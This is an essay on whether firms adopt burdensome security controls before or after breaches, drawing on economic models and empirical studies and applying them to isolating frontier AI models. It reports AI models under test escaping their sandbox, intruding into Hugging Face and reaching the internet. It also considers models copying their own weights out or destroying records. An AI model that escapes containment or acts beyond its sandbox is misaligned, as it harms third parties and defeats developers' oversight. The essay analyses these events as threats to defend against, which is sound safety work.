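# Do organizations adopt inconvenient security controls before a breach or only after one? The evidence, and what it implies for isolating frontier AI models

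## What counts as an inconvenient control, and what counts as acting before a breach

Security controls are rules, devices and programs that make an attack on an organization's computer systems harder or limit its damage. Some controls mostly just cost money, but others slow people down every working day and bring no visible benefit until an attack comes. A common complaint is that organizations accept these burdensome controls only after a breach has hurt them. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones, now have good reason to care whether this is true. Cutting such a model off from the internet and from most of the company's staff guards against theft and against harmful actions by the model, but it slows the research that produces the next model.

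### Controls that nobody notices and controls that everybody does

An inconvenient control is a security measure that makes everyday work slower or harder. Disk encryption does not qualify, because it stops a thief from reading a laptop's contents while the owner logs in as before. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. A firm can acquire such controls through routine purchasing, so having them is little evidence that it would accept inconvenience.

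Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is somewhat more inconvenient. Each login takes a few extra seconds, and an employee who has lost a phone may be unable to work until the help desk restores access. Blocking outbound traffic is more inconvenient still. Under a "default-deny" rule, company computers may contact only outside addresses the security team has approved. This makes it harder for intruders to send stolen data out, but programmers also have to ask permission to download a free software library. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted a "deny-by-default" internet policy in 2025, according to the technology news site Dataconomy, citing the Financial Times.

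A separate network is the most burdensome of these controls. Its strictest form is the air gap, which allows no network connection to outside systems. Staff may need two computers, software updates arrive late, and files have to be moved on physical media. Under RAND's highest security level, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault that has stopped a production system.

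How inconvenient a control is depends on the workplace, and specialists disagree even about the same workplace. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Some thought a lab could, without much hindrance to legitimate work, cap how fast data leaves the systems holding its models. Others expected the cap to severely harm that work and doubted it would stop anyone. Among the measures for the two highest security levels, the experts disagreed most about those expected to do considerable harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. When a lab declines such a measure, an outsider will therefore often be unable to tell whether the lab was negligent or made a defensible estimate of the measure's benefits and drawbacks.

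### Whose breach, and what prompted the control

An organization adopts a control proactively if it does so before suffering a harmful breach that the control would have prevented or limited, and reactively if it does so because of a harmful breach of its own. If criminals paralyse a hospital and a hospital in the next city responds by moving its backups to a separate network, the second hospital counts as proactive because the breach was not its own.

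The definition of proactive adoption is broad enough to cover both a firm that adopts a control because it foresaw an attack nobody had yet tried and a firm that adopts one after reading about an attack in the news. The two differ in their trigger, meaning whatever prompted the control. A trigger can be a forecast of risk, another organization's breach, a near miss, or a harmful breach of the firm's own. Recent decisions at AI companies include an example of each.

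In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acted on a forecast. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, required a stricter set of protections. It applied them anyway so that it could develop and refine them before they were needed.

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a restricted computing environment kept apart from other systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This counts as a harmful breach of OpenAI's own because its containment failed, even though the intrusion hit another company. OpenAI immediately paused part of its research computing and then began to build stronger isolation, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For Anthropic, the trigger was another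 organization's breach, which led it to review its own tests and find three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

A near miss is an event that exposes a weakness but does little or no harm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, a machine that translates website names into network addresses. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) mentions no damage, yet OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks.

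Decisions often have more than one trigger. When OpenAI explained its slowdown that August, it cited both a harmful breach, the Hugging Face intrusion, and a forecast, based on preliminary evidence, that Astra, a model then in preparation, might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability. The September near miss came only weeks after the intrusion, and a company without such a recent incident might have fixed the server and carried on. Calling a decision reactive means claiming that the organization would not have made it, or not so soon, without the breach. Outsiders can rarely establish that from a single case.

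Pressure from outside can accompany any of these triggers. A mandate is a requirement to adopt a control, set by a law, a regulator or the operator of a shared network or platform. Insurers can refuse to cover a firm without MFA, or charge it more, and competitors can make a precaution standard, so that customers expect it. A firm can face any of these pressures without having been breached. If a breach at one bank leads a regulator to require a control at every bank, most of them will adopt it both after another organization's breach and under a mandate, and an account of their motives should include both. A separate RAND review of security regimes in high-risk industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, found that federal agencies and industry consortia created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. If they were right, a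 high rate of early adoption in a regulated industry is evidence about its regulators more than about its firms' foresight.

### What isolating a frontier model means

Isolation means limiting what a system can reach and what can reach it. It ranges from default-deny network rules to full physical separation. For a frontier model, isolation is meant to prevent two dangers named in an early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*: a malicious actor might steal a model capable of helping to produce weapons of mass destruction, or a model might escape on its own during internal use.

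Protection against theft centres on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, and Anthropic has taken advantage of their size by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Copying a two-terabyte file takes about half an hour at one gigabyte per second, but slowing the connection to one megabyte per second stretches that to 23 days, which gives a security team time to notice. Rate limits do not protect everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to give some of them away.

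Containment, by contrast, keeps a model under training or testing away from outside systems. Developers let such models write and run code, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model at this stage may not yet have completed its safety training. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that companies should treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat. She did not think any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she valued it for buying time to find better solutions.

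Many of the same measures help both to prevent theft of a model's weights and to contain the model itself, since a blocked connection stops a thief and a model alike. But a lab can be advanced at one and careless about the other. A cap on outbound data that makes it impractical to steal terabytes doesn't stop a model from sending a few kilobytes of attack commands to somebody else's server. A perfectly sealed sandbox doesn't protect a second copy of the weights on an ordinary company server.

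Security controls also differ in how they inconvenience researchers. Protection against theft mostly restricts access. Anthropic requires two people to authorize access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with such access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or infeasible. The forum post *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (a SCIF is a secure room in which governments handle secret material) describes how strict access could work. Researchers would use a laptop that does little more than connect to the company's research system, with a screen and a keyboard but no USB port or printer. Secrecy about research also limits what staff can discuss. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, Dataconomy reports. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations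 after DeepSeek model concerns* links these rules to the suspicion that DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. Thiergart judged that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much for AI companies to accept, and that hardly any frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center.

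Containment mainly slows research and makes training less realistic. Kitson reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train against a stored version of the web, which cannot supply today's news or respond as a working website would. OpenAI said its new isolation requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the model activity it covered. Stopping work to deal with an incident is also expensive because costly chips sit idle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery.

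According to Kitson, OpenAI considers total isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need external connections. Models that customers use over the internet must also remain reachable. The practical question is therefore how far labs isolate models during training, testing and internal use.

### The five Security Levels

RAND proposed a scale of how well a lab protects its weights. Each Security Level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

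| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | A control that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including untargeted mass attacks | MFA |
| SL2 | Opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts by professional hackers | Disk encryption |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
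| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage of weights, with hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

RAND warned that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it. It said SL5 was impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected labs to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose project to prepare labs for SL5 began in 2025, also said in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that best practice at frontier labs fell short of that level.

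Experts agree less as the controls become more burdensome. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions about the top of the scale ranged from the view that SL3 controls would suffice against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale also leaves out containment, because RAND studied only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a lab at SL3 might have weak or strong sandboxes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to close this gap by including models that try to copy themselves out among the threats, though the draft leaves specific defences to future revisions.

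### Why early adoption is hard to measure

Breaches lead to news reports, lawsuits and official inquiries, which record what the victim did next. A firm that adopted a control early and was never attacked leaves no such record, and researchers rarely study it.

A hypothetical example shows how much studying only breached firms can mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 firms adopt MFA based on a forecast and suffer no breach. Of the other 60, 10 are breached, and 8 of those then adopt MFA. Researchers who studied only the breached firms would find that 80 percent adopted MFA afterward and might conclude that firms wait for a breach, although five times as many firms adopted it based on a forecast. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 firms with neither MFA nor a breach adopt it over the same period, perhaps because it has become cheaper. Their adoption rate is 60 percent, so if the two groups were otherwise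 alike, the breach itself explains 20 of the 80 percentage points.

Many breaches also go undetected, and victims conceal others where no law requires them to report. If 5 of those 30 firms had concealed a breach, outsiders would record five reactive decisions as proactive ones. A firm may also adopt a control because it predicts a breach, unaware that intruders are already inside its network. It has then acted on foresight, but too late. Anthropic was unaware of all three of its incidents until the report from OpenAI prompted a search for them.

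Adoption is hard to observe. In symbolic adoption, an organization has a control on paper, or has installed it, but does not use it in a way that protects anything. A survey that asks only whether a firm "has" MFA will count this as adoption. AI labs are especially opaque, because a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. Thiergart noted in 2025 that no public source gave the labs' actual Security Levels, so she gave her own estimate. RAND likewise relied on the testimony of several experts for a few advanced attack methods that some states use, because the evidence was not public.

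## Economic models of investing early or waiting

Records of breaches reveal little about firms that acted early, but economists can model what a firm should do if it weighs only costs and benefits. These models help assess whether a firm that adopts a control only after an attack has necessarily made a mistake, though they do not show how firms actually behave. Waiting is sometimes not a mistake, because the firm avoids paying for protection against threats that never arrive. But sometimes the first attack does so much damage, or harms so many other people, that waiting is very hard to defend.

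### How much one firm should spend on a known risk

The best-known model comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). It describes a firm that has one set of information to protect, such as a customer list, and must decide only how much to spend on extra security. If the chance of an attack is 50 percent, an attack would succeed 60 percent of the time without extra security, and a successful attack would cost the firm $20 million, the expected loss is $6 million. Gordon and Loeb write this loss as vL, where v is the vulnerability (here 60 percent) and L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack (here $10 million).

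Spending makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each dollar achieves less than the one before. The simplest formula they use for this is

S = v / (az + 1)

where z is the amount spent, S is the probability that an attack succeeds after the spending, and a measures how productive the spending is. If a is 1 per $1 million, the first $1 million halves the vulnerability, while the second only reduces it from a half to a third of its original level.

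The firm wants the lowest possible total of spending and remaining expected loss, z + vL/(az + 1). It should therefore keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when (az + 1)² = avL, so the best amount to spend is

z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If the expected loss is $6 million, the square root of 6 is about 2.45, so the firm should spend about $1.45 million. That spending lowers the expected loss to about $2.45 million and leaves the firm $2.1 million better off, after subtracting the spending, than if it had done nothing. Another $1 million of spending would reduce the expected loss by only about $0.7 million.

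This firm invests before any breach, based on a forecast, but knowingly accepts a 12 percent chance of one (down from 30 percent). If the breach then happens, outsiders may think the firm neglected security, even though it spent the model's optimal amount. Under this formula, that amount never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss, and Gordon and Loeb prove a limit of about 37 percent for two broad families of formulas. If the expected loss in the example were below $1 million, the optimal amount would be zero.

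In their second family of formulas, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should not try. In one numerical case, spending makes sense only if the vulnerability is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. The RAND interviewees who thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states were in effect making a similar assumption about those attackers. Their view would justify spending little on stopping such states, but not neglecting ordinary criminals.

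The model lets the firm buy security in small increments, but some inconvenient controls, such as a separate network, have to be built whole. If the firm had to pay a fixed cost of more than $2.1 million before any of its spending took effect, that cost would wipe out the gain and the firm would rationally spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it regards a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as equally bad. A firm that dislikes risk should spend more than the formula recommends. Gordon and Loeb consider risk neutrality unrealistic for enormous losses, and say their model is not meant for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets.

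The Gordon-Loeb model also assumes a fixed threat and a single period. Later researchers have loosened these assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows attacks to arrive in bursts. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs gains against costs. Any effort by this attacker makes a breach more likely, so spending based on the original model is generally too low. A defender may sometimes do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The 37 percent limit is therefore a poor guide for an organization that expects determined attackers.

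### When other people bear the loss

So far the firm has counted only its own losses. Suppose a breach would also hurt customers, other companies and the public, and including their losses raises the expected loss from $6 million to $60 million. Under the same formula, the best amount to spend rises from $1.45 million to about $6.75 million. The additional $5.3 million would reduce the expected harm to everyone from about $24.5 million to $7.7 million, so it is worth spending.

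The firm has no financial reason to spend $6.75 million on security, because that spending and its own remaining losses would add up to about $7.5 million, more than the $6 million it could expect to lose with no extra security. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A firm that doesn't bear this harm will choose too little protection even if it predicts the breach perfectly.

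When a firm must buy a control whole, an externality can determine whether it invests at all. Suppose the firm must first build a separate network for $10 million. The network would never save the firm that much in its own losses, but it would be worth building even at several times the price if everyone's losses were counted.

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* that taking outsiders into account raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of the expected harm to those outsiders. In the example, that ceiling is about $20 million, far above the $5.3 million actually needed. A regulator could use the ceiling to judge whether a requirement is excessive, but the calculation extends the original model, so it is also unsuited to catastrophes.

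*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes how liability for disputed cash machine withdrawals affected bank security. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they used the money more effectively. A firm that bears the losses may therefore choose better controls as well as more of them, and its security budget can be a misleading measure of how seriously it takes security.

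Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed making network operators pay for attacks that came from their networks. The operators could then put pressure on their users.

Competition also discourages early investment in security. In markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first company to arrive can become dominant, so Anderson considers it rational for companies to ship an insecure product and fix it in later versions. If such a company adopts an inconvenient control, it might lose its lead to a rival. Customers may not reward the careful company either, since they usually cannot see how good its security is. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*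 (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, presents a model in which this is enough to make firms under-invest. A regulator can correct the problem by setting a minimum level of security or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients.

Some direct evidence supports the claim that firms ignore costs to outsiders. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues reported that the executives they interviewed gave little, if any, thought to these externalities when deciding what to spend. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the Council of Economic Advisers warned that externalities may make under-investment rational for private firms.

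### The case for waiting

A firm can often choose between acting now and acting later, which a one-period model cannot represent. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that sensible managers may put off some security spending until a breach occurs. Gordon and colleagues restated the argument in 2015 using "real options", the economist's term for the right to make a business decision later.

The argument assumes that the firm is unsure how much a control will help, will learn more over time, and cannot get all its money back if the control proves unnecessary. Under these conditions, keeping the money for now has a value of its own. That value rises with the uncertainty and with the share of the money the firm could not recover. If the firm could resell an unneeded control at full price, it would gain nothing by waiting.

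A small example shows how this works. A control costs 3, in millions of dollars, say, including lost working time. With probability 0.3 the threat is high and the control averts a loss of 8. Otherwise the threat is low and the control averts only 0.5. Investing now yields, on average,

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0.5 − 3 = −0.25

The firm would be better off never buying the control. But suppose it waits, and that a high threat announces itself through a first loss of 2. The firm then pays 3 to avert the remaining 6, a gain of 3. If no such loss occurs, it buys nothing. Waiting therefore yields, on average,

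0.3 × (6 − 3) = 0.9

Waiting is reactive adoption, and it is the most profitable policy available to the firm. The firm suffers an avoidable loss of 2 in three cases out of ten, but in the other seven it avoids paying 3 to prevent a loss of 0.5.

If the firm could learn from another company's breach, instead of from its own, that the threat was high, it could buy the control before losing anything, and its average gain would rise from 0.9 to 0.3 × (8 − 3) = 1.5. Gordon and colleagues similarly conclude that when firms tell each other about attacks, they reduce the uncertainty that made delay attractive, so it makes sense for them to invest sooner.

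Firms may still share too little information. Each one benefits from other firms' reports whether or not it contributes any, and the executives in the interviews wanted protection from legal liability for what they disclosed. An industry as a whole can also gain only so much from waiting to learn from other firms' breaches, because some firm has to suffer the first one. If all the firms have the same weakness, a single attacker may reach many of them before they hear about it.

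### Learning from repeated attacks

The example assumed that the firm knew which control it might need. In practice, it may face dozens of possible attacks without knowing which ones criminals will find easiest. Böhme and Moore examined this situation in "The Iterated Weakest Link". In their model, the defender decides in each round which threats to guard against. The attacker, who knows the true cost of every attack, then picks the cheapest one left open.

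To protect itself in advance, a defender that does not know its weakest points would have to guard many points that nobody was going to attack. An attack reveals the weakest point, so it can be rational to start with few defences and add more as attacks occur, provided that the attacks are bearable and that adding defences later does not cost much more than building them at the start. Under-investment can then be sensible even if effective defences exist and attacks harm nobody else.

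British payment cards followed this pattern. After banks introduced chip-based checks in shops and at cash machines, criminals used cloned British cards at foreign machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud on purchases made without the physical card also rose much more than forecast, and many banks responded with devices that check a customer's PIN for online transactions. The banks could learn this way because each fraudulent payment was a limited loss. The case also shows a weakness of planning ahead, since a defence based on a poor forecast may just send attackers elsewhere.

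In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove that a defender who only reacts can eventually do about as well as one who planned with full knowledge. They represent an organization's systems as a map of the steps an intruder can take, such as moving from a public web server to a customer database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and the more money a step receives, the more an intruder must pay to use it. After each attack, the defender learns which steps the intruder took and shifts money towards them.

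The benchmark is a defender who knows the whole map from the start but must commit to one division of the budget. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender approaches, or falls below, its average profit against the best fixed division. When the attacker repeatedly uses a poorly defended route, the defender reinforces it, and the route becomes less profitable. The defender makes its worst mistakes early, so their effect on the average fades over more rounds.

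A reactive defender can even do better than one who plans ahead. Suppose only one of ten equally accessible targets is worth anything to an attacker. A planner who does not know which one will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return on each dollar of effort will be ten times what it would be if the planner had known. A reactive defender learns which target matters by watching where attackers go.

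The theorem holds only if the defender can observe attacks, move money and staff between defences without penalty, and survive every attack. The defender also needs experience of many attacks. For a system with 100 possible steps, after 230 attacks the largest term in the guarantee still allows the attacker an average advantage equal to a tenth of the defence budget. Reducing that to a hundredth takes 23,000 attacks. These are worst-case limits, and a defender may well learn faster, but the result clearly suits a bank fighting daily card fraud better than an organization that expects one serious attack in a decade.

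The theorem also does not justify having no security budget until something goes wrong, because the budget is fixed and the proof concerns only how to divide it. The proof measures what attackers gain rather than what victims lose, so an attack that shuts down a hospital may count as a success for the defender if it earns the criminal very little. Barth and colleagues recommend considering all past attacks, with less weight on older ones, rather than responding to each breach by buying whatever would have stopped it. They also recommend investing early in monitoring and in the ability to change defences quickly, so even an otherwise reactive firm has to do some preparation in advance.

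### When waiting fails

Waiting works when the first loss is small enough to serve as a warning. If the high-threat loss is 20 and falls all at once, investing now in the earlier control that costs 3 yields 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.5 − 3 = 3.35. Waiting yields 0, because the firm learns that the threat is high only after the entire loss has occurred. Barth and colleagues concede that their own method has the same limitation, since after a catastrophic attack there is no "next round" in which to apply the lesson.

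The larger loss alone would not change the decision. If the firm lost only 2 of the 20 before it could react, waiting would yield 0.3 × (18 − 3) = 4.5, more than investing now.

| Loss if the threat is high | Gain from investing now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 8, of which 2 falls before the firm can react | −0.25 | 0.9 |
| 8, all at once | −0.25 | 0 |
| 20, of which 2 falls before the firm can react | 3.35 | 4.5 |
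| 20, all at once | 3.35 | 0 |

If the total loss is 20, waiting is still better as long as the first blow costs less than about 5.8. That blow includes everything the firm loses while it installs the control. A firm can require a second login step within days, but a separate network may take months to build. For the most burdensome controls, even a gradual attack can therefore do most of its damage before the defence is ready.

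A near miss could make waiting worthwhile, since it would warn the firm without harming it. Suppose that a harmless warning precedes some sudden disasters but not others, and that the firm can act on a warning in time. If a warning always came, waiting would yield 0.3 × (20 − 3) = 5.1. Waiting therefore beats the 3.35 from investing now only if at least 66 percent of sudden disasters are preceded by a warning, which is a fairly bold assumption.

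Waiting also fails if nobody notices the first loss. In the case where 2 of the 20 falls early, the gain of 4.5 assumes that the firm always detects the early loss. If it detects fewer than about three in four such losses, investing now is better. Monitoring is therefore much more valuable to a firm that plans to wait than to one that has already adopted the control.

If part of the loss falls on other people, waiting may suit the firm and still be the wrong decision. Suppose the firm bears 8 of the sudden loss of 20 and everyone else bears 12. Investing now would yield −0.25 for the firm, so it declines, although the combined gain to the firm and everyone else would have been 3.35. The firm may still decline to invest after a breach, because even though it has learned that the threat is real, others will again bear part of the harm from the next breach.

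### Stolen weights and escaped models

A theft of model weights probably meets all the conditions under which waiting fails. A lab cannot recall a stolen copy or secure it by isolating the original afterwards. The lab may lose part of its lead over competitors, but if someone uses the model to attack computer systems or develop a weapon, most of the harm will fall on people who had no say in how the lab protected it. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the original files stay in place and still work. Limiting the rate of outbound data makes it more likely that the lab will notice in time.

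A lab can survive the theft of a model because it can still protect the next one, and because stolen weights lose some of their commercial value as better models appear. This does little for people harmed by the stolen model, and a lab can learn from a theft only if it detects it.

The case is more mixed for a model that reaches outside systems during training or testing. Such an event can harm others, as the Hugging Face intrusion did, and it can go undetected, as Anthropic's three incidents did at first. But it may be reversible, because a lab can cut the connection, stop the model and repair the sandbox. OpenAI therefore had another chance to improve its controls after the intrusion, which was the kind of harmful warning that the case for waiting depends on.

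That would not be true if a model copied its own weights to a computer outside the lab's control. The lab could no longer end the incident by shutting down its own machines, and the escape would have the same lasting consequences as a theft. A model could also do permanent damage without copying itself, for example by destroying records or disabling equipment that people depend on. Whether a lab can safely learn from escapes therefore depends on what the model can do once it is out.

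This is a problem for any lab that relies on past incidents, because each new model may be more capable than the ones involved in those incidents. Barth and colleagues' defender protects a system whose weak points and rewards stay the same, even if it discovers them gradually, whereas a lab has to contain a succession of models, and limited harm from one is weak evidence that the next will do no worse. An isolated network is expensive and hard to resell, which is a good reason to hesitate before building one. But it also takes a long time to build, so a lab that waits for the first serious escape may have to choose between stopping its research and continuing with defences that have already failed.

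## Company records before and after a breach

In theory, a firm can sometimes do well by waiting for its first loss before adopting security controls. To find out whether breaches change what firms do, researchers need records from before and after the breach, and the same records for similar firms that were not breached.

### Security products before and after ransomware

Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, studied 102 US organizations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. In these attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers paired each victim with an organization that had reported no attack but was of similar size and in the same narrow industry. They then used a commercial database to compare the security products that all 204 organizations had installed in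 2018 and in 2022. They chose dates well before and after the attacks because they often knew only the year of an attack.

The researchers cared more about the breadth of an organization's security than about its number of products, since several products may be firewalls that do the same job. Their measures of breadth included how many of the database's twelve product categories an organization had, and how many of five functions defined by NIST, the US standards agency, its products covered (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). They also singled out four core categories: firewalls, identity and access management (which controls who can log in to what), endpoint security (which protects individual computers), and systems that collect and analyse security alerts.

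The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. Victims went from covering an average of 1.54 functions to 2.42, a gain of 0.88. The other organizations gained 0.41 without any reported attack, so nearly half of the victims' gain would probably have happened anyway. The general trend does not explain the remaining 0.47.

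| Average per organization | Attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Extra gain among the attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core categories, out of 4 | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All categories, out of 12 | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |

The clearest difference is in the core categories, where organizations without a reported attack added nothing in four years, while victims added an average of 0.6 of a category. Across all twelve categories, the general trend accounts for about two thirds of the victims' gain. Victims also added about 1.5 more products in total than the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

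Even after a ransomware attack, the average victim covered fewer than half of the five functions. The database may miss some products, so true coverage could be higher, but most victims evidently still lacked complete defences.

Hajizada and colleagues also report that victims moved towards the largest vendors and towards "platform" vendors, which sell products in several categories. The platform result is less striking in raw numbers. Victims went from 0.76 platform products to 7.31, and the other organizations from 1.04 to 7.25, so victims started slightly behind and caught up. The researchers' statistical test uses logarithms, which give great weight to organizations that started with no platform products.

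A single contract with a platform vendor can cover several categories, and much of what it supplies may run in the background. The database does not record whether an organization divided its network or blocked outbound traffic. The study is therefore good evidence that victims buy more kinds of security, but weaker evidence that they accept more inconvenience.

### Spending, hiring and research

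Most breaches do much less harm than ransomware and are easier to ignore. Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, used a British government survey that asked organizations about their most disruptive breach or attack of the past year. In only about 4 percent of the 722 responses from 2018 to 2020, the organization said it had increased security spending to prevent a recurrence. The average cost of these incidents was also low, close to the survey's band of £1,000 to £5,000.

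The 4 percent figure concerns security budgets, so it doesn't measure how many firms adopted new controls. A firm can restrict access to its files or retrain its staff without a bigger budget, and some inconvenient controls cost almost nothing to buy. But the figure is some evidence that an ordinary breach seldom leads a firm to reconsider how much it spends on security.

Costlier breaches were more likely to lead to higher spending. The survey sorted costs into twelve bands, from under £100 to £5 million or more, and each step up raised the odds of higher spending by about 27 percent. The increase per step was about 69 percent if an outsider such as a bank or a customer found the breach, and 12 percent if the firm found it itself. Shaikh and Siponen argue that firms take outside detection as a sign that their own monitoring is weak.

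Only about 30 firms had increased spending, so these percentages are imprecise. The result for cost is fairly solid, but the result for detection depends on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Firms also respond to breaches by hiring. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared online job advertisements from about 1,400 US organizations that had suffered a breach with those from almost 88,000 that had no recorded breach. In the six months after a breach became public, the chance that the breached organization advertised a security job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points relative to the others, and the chance that it advertised a legal or public relations job rose by the same amount.

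Several details suggest that the breach itself prompted the security hiring. Hiring rose 3.6 points after hacking and card fraud, but the researchers found no increase after the loss of paper records or portable devices. Advertisements for unrelated jobs did not increase, so the breached companies were not simply growing faster. The response also took time, with an increase of 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 in the next three.

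Breached firms advertised for security analysts and for people to run databases and networks, but Bana and colleagues found no significant increase in advertisements for network architects, whom a firm might want if it planned to rebuild its network in separate parts. A firm could also hire a contractor for that work, which job advertisements would not reveal. The researchers describe the overall effect on security hiring as small and suggest that many firms still lack a strong enough incentive. When a breach drew a surge of press coverage and internet searches, breached firms shifted their recruiting towards security staff and away from lawyers and publicists.

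Some of a firm's response to a breach may not appear in its security budget, because replacing an old computer system can remove a weakness that security products only guard. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, discusses a study of 311 listed US firms that compared IT investment with disclosed breaches. The study measured security awareness by counting related terms in the firms' regulatory filings. Firms that were more aware of threats responded to breaches by investing more in IT generally than in security. A researcher who looked only for new security products would miss this investment and might conclude that such a firm had done little.

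A breach can also draw money and attention away from other work. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Hajizada and colleagues, found that firms raised their IT spending after a breach but started fewer new IT projects. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined 928 breach disclosures by listed US firms between 2004 and 2024. In the years after a disclosure, research and development spending was lower by about 3 percent of sales. It averaged 11 percent of sales across the sample. The researchers suggest that firms cut risky long-term projects to reassure investors.

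The cut in research spending was larger in high-tech firms and smaller in service firms. The estimated extra cut for high-tech firms is 13 percent of sales, which is more than the average firm's total research spending, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size. The researchers did not trace whether the money went to security instead. If the direction is right, a research company that delays a control to protect its research may still have to cut some of that research after a breach.

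### Whether the breach caused the change

The ransomware study compares only two dates, so the order of events is somewhat uncertain. An organization that bought a firewall in 2019 and was attacked in late 2020 would count as having added it afterward. The researchers also had only one observation before the attacks, so they could not check whether victims were already adding products faster than their counterparts. The hiring study is stronger on this point because it followed firms over several periods and found no significant difference in security hiring before the breach.

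Victims may also differ from other firms in ways that affect both their risk of a breach and their security purchases. *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, describes a study of 1,014 breaches in which large firms, and firms that spent more on research, equipment and advertising, were more likely to suffer repeated incidents. Such firms might buy more security even without a breach. Matching by industry and size removes part of this problem, and the two groups in the ransomware study had almost identical security in 2018. But a firm that moved much of its business online in 2019 could have become more attractive to attackers and also bought more security products because of the move, and matching on 2018 data would not account for that.

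Some of the organizations counted as unattacked may have quietly paid a ransom and then improved their defences. That would make the two groups look more alike, and the study would understate the effect of an attack. On the other hand, a victim whose breach becomes public has to face customers, reporters and perhaps lawsuits, so it may improve its defences more than a victim that keeps its breach secret.

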